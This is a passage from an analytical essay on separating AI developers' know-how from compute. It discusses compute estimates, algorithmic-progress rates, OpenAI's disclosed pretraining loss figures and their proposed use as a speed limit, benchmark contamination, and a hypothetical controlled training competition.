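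OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's compute, and the figure comes from a website's estimates. It is about 20 times as high as other estimates imply, since ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁶. With the lower figure, and the same 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute, compute explains only about three quarters of the improvement. GPT-4.5 would then be six to seven times as efficient as Llama 2 in its use of compute, whereas the higher figure makes it look inefficient. The general finding is more reliable than this example, because compute was still the dominant factor when Mertens and colleagues dropped the 16 models whose figures came from that website.

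A deeper problem is that the study's data include only finished models. If very large runs require skill, the teams with the most compute in the data are also the skilled ones, and the analysis will count some of the effect of skill as an effect of compute. The study makes a strong case that the leaders pulled ahead by using far more compute, but it can't show that a newcomer with the same processors would have been able to use them.

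### How fast methods improve for everyone

Two equally skilled teams will get different results if one starts later and has more published work to read. Researchers have tried to measure this effect by estimating how much less compute is needed each year to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that such estimates can vary about tenfold depending on how difficult the chosen result is.

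For language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. They measured how much capability rose with compute within each of three Llama families, where the training recipe stayed the same. They then attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods:

annual saving = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

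The first number is the capability gained per year at fixed compute, and the second is the gain from multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7. Together they imply that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models imply 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The researchers excluded distilled models for the reason Minitron illustrates.

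*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure of 16 to 60 times a year. Its estimate is based on the models that needed the least training compute for their level of capability, so it measures how quickly old results become easier to reproduce. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is based on the models that were the most capable when released. When they also looked at the most efficient models, their estimate rose to 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

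These rates describe the whole field, and followers can pick up many of the improvements by reading. At a sixfold gain per year, a six-month lead is worth about 2.4 times the compute, which is more than the estimated gap between Moonshot and Microsoft. MAI-Base-1 came about a year after Kimi K2 and should have been the more efficient of the two, yet the estimate puts Kimi K2 ahead. Perhaps Microsoft was behind in its methods, or its choice to train for longer outweighed a year of progress. Much of the sixfold gain may also come from post-training, which a comparison of base models doesn't capture.

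### OpenAI's own loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses for the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He calls the loss by another name, log-perplexity. OpenAI measured it on a fixed snapshot of company code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

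GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. The figures are also a rare consistent record of one company's pretraining.

OpenAI's figures would be more useful for measuring know-how if it had also published the compute. Pachocki attributes a steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without saying how much came from each. Even their combined effect is hard to calculate, because it depends on α and the floor. With no floor, going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to multiplying compute by 6 if α is 0.1 and by 37 if α is 0.05. With a floor of 0.5, the factors are about 95 and 9,000, respectively.

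Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the floor. He also notes that companies use different test texts and training data, that the loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that it leaves out progress after pretraining, such as reasoning. He adds that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they trained on. A team could therefore lower its loss on this test just by training on more code.

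The blog thezvi notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's products had improved enormously. The chart leaves out whatever OpenAI learned about post-training in that time. The blog also says that a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted the curve, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects its shape is an artefact of the measurement.

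Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) makes the same point mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 nine times and 0.001 once, so it gets nine right with an average loss of 1.15. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 eight times and 0.4 twice, so it gets eight right but has a lower average loss of 0.27.

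A developer could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch such an obvious trick but might miss subtler ones. They are less worried about differences between companies' tests, because a third party could build a shared test.

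Microsoft has made one such comparison. With OpenAI's permission, it tested a newer model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, which its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, described as close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their numbers are directly comparable. A second company could therefore reach the level of an OpenAI model from earlier the same year, but without compute figures we can't tell whether Microsoft was as efficient. Microsoft also isn't a typical outsider, since it has long had a licence to OpenAI's models.

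### Leaked tests and bought data

Test questions also leak into training data, which can inflate scores. People copy public tests to GitHub, often with the answers. Microsoft AI found that data it had added to improve programming also raised scores on obscure general knowledge. It now removes passages that closely resemble test questions and excludes whole websites, but still calls its methods imperfect. A team that cleans its data can look less skilled than one that doesn't. By the formula above, a leak that lifts a score from 50% to 62% looks like a fourfold gain in efficiency.

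It is also unclear whether private data should count as know-how. Microsoft AI buys some of its text from suppliers it doesn't name. If that text made the model better, Microsoft's lead over a team without it would reflect money as much as know-how, although knowing what to buy is a skill. Mertens and colleagues don't try to separate the two. Their developer effect combines datasets, teacher models and good engineering, so it measures everything a company has besides compute.

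### An experiment that would isolate know-how

A cleaner test would give different teams the same job. Suppose an organiser recruits eight teams of ten competent engineers. Four teams include several people who have worked on large runs, and the other four include none. Every team gets the same raw text, the same open software and 4,096 identical GPUs for 60 days. No team may train on another model's output. The teams can divide the time between trial runs and the main run as they like, because planning that split is part of the skill.

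At the deadline, the organiser measures each base model's bits per byte on new text that no team has seen. A team whose run has broken down submits its last good checkpoint, so failed runs still count. The organiser also trains models with one standard recipe at several sizes to estimate α and the floor, then converts each team's result into a multiplier. The multiplier would include both goodput and the quality of the methods, the two factors that turn nominal compute into useful compute.

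At $2 per GPU-hour, each team would need about $12 million of computing time, and all eight would need about $94 million. The result would still be rough, because if teams with similar experience typically differed by a factor of 1.5, a gap between the groups of less than about a factor of two could easily be luck.

With more teams, the organiser could also find out what kind of know-how the newcomers lack. Some inexperienced teams would get the complete logs and internal notes from an earlier large run, and others would get one veteran adviser. If the documents closed the gap, the newcomers had mainly lacked information that an experienced team had written down but not published. If only the adviser helped, at least some of the missing knowledge was unwritten, and perhaps tacit.

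*Singularity-Bench* already uses much of this design for AI agents. It gives them all the same data and hardware, but only four GPUs for 12 hours. A university could afford a version for people at that scale, but it would leave out cluster failures and the instabilities that appear only in large models. The 4,096-GPU version would include some of both. However, at the average speed of Meta's chips when training Llama 3.1 405B, each team would have only about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of what that model took in 2024. The results would therefore be more informative about the skill needed to train a good open model than about the skill needed at the frontier.
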